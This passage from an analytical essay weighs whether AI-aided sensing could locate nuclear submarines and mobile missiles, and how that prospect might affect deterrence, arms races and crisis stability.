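Pimpale points out that most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines on patrol in peacetime. The rest are in port, where satellites can see them. A surprise attack on a country with one or two submarines at sea would therefore require a much smaller search than the one in Stefanick's example. It might require no search at all if an attack submarine could follow each missile submarine out of port unnoticed.

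### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, forecasts that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar in the 20th century. AI would combine data from satellites, robot ships, underwater drones and magnetic detectors, and predict where submarines were likely to go next. Internet cables on the seabed could also act as microphones, because sound slightly strains the optical fibres inside them.

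Each of these ideas has some physical basis, and the cables are attractive because they already cross the oceans. But Stupples gives no detection ranges or false-alarm rates for the combined system, and calls the vision "technically ambitious". According to the forecast, magnetic detectors could in theory sense a hull tens of kilometres away, but the magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance and would be very faint at that range. The forecast also mentions Sea Hunter, an American robot ship that followed a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods. A surface ship can do that in friendly waters, but it would be an easy target in a Russian or Chinese bastion.

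The boldest claim comes from Chinese articles, possibly published with official approval, which describe an AI-assisted network that would cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Asia Times reports a reply by Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They say such a result would need several layers of connected active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on the sounds of the target submarines. China has worked for years on an "Undersea Great Wall" of sensors in places such as the South China Sea, but Black and Kaushal see no proof that it has built and tested a large enough network to achieve the 5% figure.

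Even if the 5% figure were right, it would apply only to submarines that enter waters near China. Those would mostly be American attack submarines, including any hunting Chinese missile submarines. American missile submarines have little need to go there because they can fire from thousands of kilometres away. So a working Undersea Great Wall would make China's second strike safer and leave the American one largely unaffected, much as Stefanick would predict.

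There is better evidence that AI is already useful in sonar work. In July 2026 the US Navy tested Lockheed Martin's AI system SensorMAX during the RIMPAC naval exercise near Hawaii. Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, reports that helicopters dropped sonobuoys (floating sonar sensors) and the software helped crews identify the sounds. When a new sound came in, people labelled it, retrained the software and sent the update back to the helicopter. Lockheed says that retraining took less than five minutes and that a crew could monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before.

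The test showed that a navy can update its software in the middle of an operation, and that AI can reduce the work of a crew already searching the right area. Peck gives no detection range or false-alarm rate, and doesn't say what kind of submarine was the target. The test therefore doesn't show that the system can hear a quiet submarine from farther away or help find one somewhere in the Pacific.

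### Could AI invent a better way to look?

All of these studies assess known technologies. AI might discover others, or improve the known ones much faster than anyone expects. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of progress, and Stefanick's 20 years would shrink to two.

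Pruet and colleagues present the idea that AI could help find submarines as a thought experiment, not a prediction. Their most concrete example is the search for new superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance and can be used to make very sensitive magnetic detectors. Existing superconductors need extreme cooling. AI has shown promise in the search for ones that work at higher temperatures, which would be easier to use at sea, but Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough.

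Pimpale considers how a country could turn a lead in AI into a lead in finding submarines. Software does much of the work, such as processing signals, combining sensor data and steering drones, and AI can improve software quickly. Pimpale estimates that if AI speeds up design and production enough, a country could locate enough of a rival's submarines within two to four years. The rival would need at least five to seven years to build new submarines, even with AI doing most of the design, and could be vulnerable in the meantime.

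The essay sets this in the mid-2030s and expects AI to handle software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. That forecast already looks cautious, since by late 2026 the leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The sceptics' confidence about the next 20 years depends partly on research continuing at roughly its usual speed, which may not happen.

However, Pimpale finds no single technology that would be enough to locate missile submarines, and expects them to keep their advantage if sonar software is the only thing that improves. A combination of methods would have to succeed, and some of them have physical limits. Faster research can bring a detector closer to those limits but not past them.

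Cloud interferes with lidar, but Pimpale suggests that an attacker could choose a clear day. If five patrol areas were each clear half the time, independently, all five would be clear on about 11 days a year, so the idea is not absurd. If each were clear only a fifth of the time, this would happen about once every nine years. The submarines would also have to be within about 200 metres of the surface, although China is working on lidar that could reach 500 metres.

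A more exotic possibility is to detect neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits in huge numbers and no shielding can stop. Neutrino detectors have usually been enormous because neutrinos hardly interact with anything, but researchers recently detected some from a reactor with a target weighing only 3 kg. But a detector that works 20 metres from a reactor would receive 250,000 times fewer neutrinos from it at 10 km. Pimpale treats the idea as a wildcard, and some of the quantum effects that might make it practical are speculative.

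The attacker then has to build the system. Pimpale considers production at scale the biggest uncertainty, because much manufacturing knowledge is in workers' heads and hard to automate. O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, reports that the US Navy's large Orca underwater drone is about five years late, and that another, Manta Ray, is about a decade from being operational. AI could shorten the design work, but the attacker would still have to test the equipment at sea and make thousands of copies.

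The estimate of two to four years also underrates the defender. A country that notices a new network of sensors can respond without building a new submarine. It can order its existing submarines to go slower and deeper, send more of them to sea, jam the sensors, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Pimpale knows that visible preparations would provoke such responses, and suggests hiding the preparations, for instance by secretly giving Starlink communications satellites a radar function. But radar satellites would still have to detect the faint wakes of slow, deep submarines, and nobody has shown that this works reliably.

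AI-driven research is most worrying where sensors are already in the water, because a better algorithm could spread through an existing sonar network in days, and the rival might not know. Better algorithms are also the only kind of improvement that Sanchez thinks will help. How much they would help depends on how much information about submarines today's software misses in the noise. Outsiders cannot measure this because the best recordings are secret. If the software misses a lot, China would probably have more to fear than the United States, whose submarines are quieter and spread over far more ocean.

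Davis's wording in 2019, "If it were eventually possible", still fits the evidence. Davis expected any breakthrough to come from a mixture of methods, and Pimpale reaches the same view after examining each method. Stefanick and Sanchez would put "eventually" at least two decades away. Davis wrote about submarines in general, but finding an American submarine in the open Pacific looks like a much more remote possibility than finding a Chinese one leaving port.

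## What happens to nuclear stability if states think their forces can be found?

The United States wants to find North Korea's mobile missiles, but a radar satellite that looks for them also passes over China. Chinese officers can follow the satellite's orbit but can't see the software that searches its images, and they can't be sure the United States won't use it against their own launchers. If China builds more missiles to be safe, American planners will have more to worry about too.

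In a security dilemma, one state's steps to become safer make another feel threatened and respond. Davis expects AI to cause one even if nobody attempts a disarming strike. He hedges most of what he writes about the technology, but he writes without hedging that the theoretical ability to disarm a rival "inevitably triggers a classic security dilemma" and is "guaranteed to provoke countermeasures".

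### How threatened states might respond

Davis expects threatened countries to harden their forces, camouflage them and improve their defences. He suggests that Russian and Chinese interest in anti-satellite weapons and in hypersonic vehicles, which can manoeuvre around missile defences, may already be such a response. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, reprinted from Foreign Affairs, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) add riskier possibilities. A worried state might build more warheads, order its launcher crews to drive faster, or give them more authority to fire on their own, so that they depend less on radio messages an enemy could intercept.

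Extra warheads threaten a rival more than camouflage nets do, because the rival can't be sure that the warheads are only for retaliation. Faster driving and looser control over launches make accidents more likely whatever the rival does. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that deterrence would probably survive these moves and countermoves, but that they amount to a nuclear arms race.

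### Why one survivor matters

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The table shows how many would survive, with two variations.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
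| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 200 | 99% | 2 | 13% |

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it destroys all of them only 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). In the other 63% of cases, at least one launcher survives and can fire at a city.

Davis makes the same point without numbers. He writes that an attack with slightly better odds of destroying all but a few of a rival's weapons would still carry "catastrophic risks", and that is before considering the aftermath of such a war. This half of his argument explains why leaders would hold back. It can seem inconsistent with the security dilemma, because if no sensible leader would attack, states would seem to have no reason to arm against an attack.

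An attacker would face a 63% chance of retaliation, which is a good reason not to attack. But if it attacked anyway, the defender would have a 37% chance of losing every launcher, and no government would leave its survival to those odds. The defender can therefore be right to arm even against an attacker that has good reason to hold back.

How the defender strengthens its force makes a large difference. Doubling the force from 100 to 200 launchers would cut the chance of losing them all from 37% to 13%. Camouflaging the original 100 so that the attacker's chance of destroying each one fell from 99% to 95% would cut it to 0.6%, and would probably cost less and alarm the rival less.

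All of these figures assume that the attacker's mistakes are independent, but a successful decoy scheme would save many launchers at once. Suppose the attacker has a 98% chance of seeing through the decoys and destroying all 100 launchers, and a 2% chance of falling for them and missing 50. Each launcher still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, and on average one still survives. But compared with independent mistakes, the chance of destroying every launcher rises from 37% to 98%, and the chance that 50 survive rises from practically zero to 2%.

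The attacker can't measure that 2%, because only an actual attack would fully test the defender's tricks. Lalwani asked the podcast's listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. Even a president who believed this might refuse to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis.

### When waiting looks worse than striking

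Davis's reassurance works best in peacetime, when a leader who doesn't strike can expect peace to continue. In a crisis, a leader who waits may be attacked first.

Suppose each missile that gets through destroys one city. A state that strikes first would leave the enemy with ten missiles and so lose ten cities. A state that waits would lose no cities if the enemy never attacks and 100 if it does. A leader who cared only about the expected number of cities lost would strike once the chance of an enemy attack passed 10%. If better surveillance meant that only one enemy missile survived a first strike, that threshold would fall to 1%. Real leaders can negotiate and have other reasons not to start a nuclear war, but the example shows how better tracking could make a false rumour more dangerous.

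US policy has long accepted part of this logic. Under damage limitation, a country targets its rival's nuclear forces to reduce the harm they could do, even if it can't destroy them all. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics are less convinced, since even 10% of Russia's weapons would devastate the United States. But people who favour damage limitation see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If they are right, AI could affect decisions about war long before it made possible a strike that could destroy every weapon.

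Davis gives a historical example that suggests poor odds don't restrain every government, although he uses it to show that politics matters as well as capability. Before Pearl Harbor, the United States knew that Japan could send a fleet across the Pacific, but underestimated the risks that Japan was willing to take.

Bracken's report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute is more specific about how a crisis could get worse. Moving mobile missiles out of their bases makes them harder to destroy, but it also looks like preparation for an attack. Modern surveillance would probably detect the move, and might also detect crews fitting the warheads. A rival that could still see the launchers would have a reason to strike before they disappeared. A government might also disperse its missiles to show that it was willing to risk war, much as the United States kept armed bombers in the air during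 Cold War crises. Bracken thinks military planners and academics have paid too little attention to this kind of signalling, so a president might first have to make sense of it during a real emergency.

### Launch on warning

Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. It then no longer matters much whether the enemy has found the launchers, because the launchers will be empty when the enemy's weapons arrive. But leaders may have only minutes to decide whether the attack is real. A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Foundation for American Innovation fellow Govind Pimpale writes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes.

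Davis thought that governments might move towards launch on warning if submarines could be tracked. The United States and Russia already had that option, and the Carnegie Endowment (2015) saw no reason to believe that either had given it up since the Cold War. Those two countries would rely on it more heavily if they feared their forces could be found. Launch on warning would be a bigger change for a country with fewer warning sensors and less practice at interpreting their data.

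Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls that in 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely showed incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. AI might recognise real launches sooner and give leaders more time to think, but developers would have to train it mostly on simulated attacks. Horowitz also cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid overlooked events that it had missed and followed its advice when it was wrong. An officer with better software than Petrov's might therefore be less likely to question a false alarm.

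### What moved Russia and China?

If Davis is right about the security dilemma, Russia and China should already be changing their forces because they fear the United States can find them. Both have changed their forces, but it is much harder to establish why.

Davis's main example is Vladimir Putin's speech of March 2018, in which he presented new Russian weapons as "invincible" against existing and future missile defences. Davis reads the speech as an effort to preserve mutual assured destruction, because Russia could still retaliate if the weapons could get past American defences.

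This is a reasonable reading, and the survivor example shows why missile defence would worry Moscow. If each launcher carries one warhead and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, a defence that stops four in five warheads raises the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed from 37% to 82%. But a missile that can dodge interceptors is no safer on the ground, where an attacker might find it before launch. In the speech, Putin blamed America's 2002 withdrawal from a treaty limiting missile defences. The speech is therefore good evidence that Russia feared for its ability to retaliate, but weak evidence that it feared AI-supported surveillance.

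Putin's speech also described an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, now called Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz offers another explanation for these weapons. He suggests that such ideas appeal to Russia because its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States, so it may have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

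There is less evidence about China. In May 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that China's nuclear arsenal would double over the next decade. Bracken writes that this expected growth "may reflect" a judgement by China that AI-directed searches will make its missiles vulnerable. That is a guess, and he cites no Chinese official or document to support it.

Since then, China has built hundreds of new missile silos. A country that no longer trusted hiding to protect its missiles might well do this. But silos also let a country fire quickly, and a larger arsenal can overwhelm missile defences or match a rival's. The silos are consistent with Bracken's guess but don't favour it over these other explanations.

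Bracken's parallel with the 1980s is better evidence that fear alone can matter. The United States was then putting several accurate warheads on each missile, improving its ability to hunt submarines and planning a missile defence in space. Bracken calls the resulting first-strike threat theoretical, but it led to paranoia and dangerous nuclear practices in Moscow. This fits both parts of Davis's argument, because American leaders held back from attacking and Soviet leaders were frightened anyway.

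### Does confidence make states more careful?

Horowitz extends the question from missiles, which are Davis's main concern, to how frightened states use AI. He argues that the more confident a country is in its second strike, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in its own nuclear forces, for example by automating early warning or putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. He expects a country that feels highly vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting.

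Together, the two arguments imply a worse outcome than either does alone. One country uses AI to look for its rival's launchers. The rival loses confidence that they can stay hidden and automates part of its nuclear forces, which makes an accident more likely. The first country is then in more danger than before it started looking, even if its search never worked very well.

This depends on the rival noticing the threat. A government that is slow to see it, as Bracken thought Pakistan's and North Korea's were, has no special reason to automate. Davis's use of "inevitably" has the same problem, because better software for analysing existing images doesn't require new satellites or factories that a rival could see. The rival might miss a real breakthrough or, just as easily, imagine one that hasn't happened.

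Horowitz also worries that the searching country may overrate its surveillance. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after they are disappointed, until experience teaches them what it can do. He thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability, partly because overconfident leaders may take more chances in a crisis. Militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly, which should catch some of this overconfidence, but they can't test a disarming strike.

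Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that AI will have any single effect on deterrence. In an essay for Perry World House, she calls much of the talk of transformation hype and points out that better information can strengthen deterrence. States often misjudge each other's abilities and intentions, and AI might help them misjudge less. A satellite image showing a rival's launchers still in their garages could calm a crisis.

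But an attacker can use the same image as a list of targets. Lonergan recognises a related difficulty, which is that governments keep their AI capabilities secret and so can't easily show a rival what they have or prove what they lack. Her essay usefully corrects the idea that better surveillance must be destabilising, but more information is most reassuring when both countries' weapons could survive an attack anyway.

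### If one country gets far ahead

Davis also expects any advantage from AI to be short-lived, because allies and adversaries are all adopting it. He writes that the basic calculus of deterrence "remains sturdy". Competition can even be stabilising if it preserves a balance of power.

Stability depends on whether each side could still retaliate after an attack. If each gets better at hiding its forces as fast as the other gets better at finding them, both could, and neither would gain by attacking. But Davis also expects Russia and China to build their own versions of the American system, with surveillance, precise weapons and missile defences. If each side could disarm the other by striking first, both would have a strong reason to do so, even though their forces were equal.

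A short-lived advantage could also be enough for a disarming strike, which only has to work once. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the important question is whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, a country could be vulnerable for a time, and a rival that expected this vulnerability to end might feel pressure to attack before it did. He and Lalwani still think many constraints would remain. Armies absorb new technology slowly, and in the late 1940s the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and chose not to attack the Soviet Union.

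Pimpale's essay in AI Frontiers gives a reason to think that a lead might last longer than Davis expects. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A threatened country can then protect its deterrent by building more missiles, because its rival has to spend ten times as much to stop them. If AI cut the rival's price per interceptor to $100,000 and the threatened country had no comparable AI, the rival could cancel each dollar spent on new missiles for ten cents.

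A country that thinks its nuclear forces can be found might try to sabotage its rival's AI or attack its satellites. Arms control would be difficult because the leading country would gain little from a treaty that gave up its lead. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race to build it won't rule the world, and that if it threatens deterrence, rivals will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

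Davis's reassurance depends on rivals keeping up with each other in AI, which they don't do in Pimpale's scenario. However, the cost argument is strongest when the weaker country responds with more missiles. In the survivor example, modest camouflage helped more than 100 extra launchers, and cheap interceptors don't make nets over roads obsolete.

### Davis's forecast for Europe and Asia

Davis forecast that AI-supported surveillance would probably affect stability in Europe and Asia by 2029, and he expected the United States and its allies to benefit first. He thought AI would help them overcome Russian and Chinese missile batteries, and that building the systems together would strengthen extended deterrence, the American promise to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

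By late 2026 the forecast has about three years left. Its prediction about deployment looks right. AI is now routine in American image analysis, and NATO's purchase of the Maven software in 2025 is the sort of allied cooperation Davis had in mind. It is unclear whether any of this has made war less likely, and Horowitz finds too little evidence to assess empirically how AI affects strategic stability. Allies also need to believe that the United States would fight for them, and better sensors can't establish that it would.

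Davis argued that if AI helped the United States defeat Russian or Chinese forces quickly in a conventional war, the losing side might use a nuclear weapon to avoid humiliation. Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an attack on a conventional battery could also look like the start of a disarming strike. The expected benefit to alliances and the threat to nuclear stability come partly from the same capability.

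South Asia, Davis's regional speciality, gets little attention in the forecast, but the most worrying recent case comes from there. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan didn't respond with nuclear weapons, which supports Davis's view that deterrence is sturdy. Such infrastructure is mostly fixed in place, so India probably didn't need AI to find it. But Pakistan now has more reason to move its missiles out of their bases early in the next crisis, which Bracken fears could provoke an attack.
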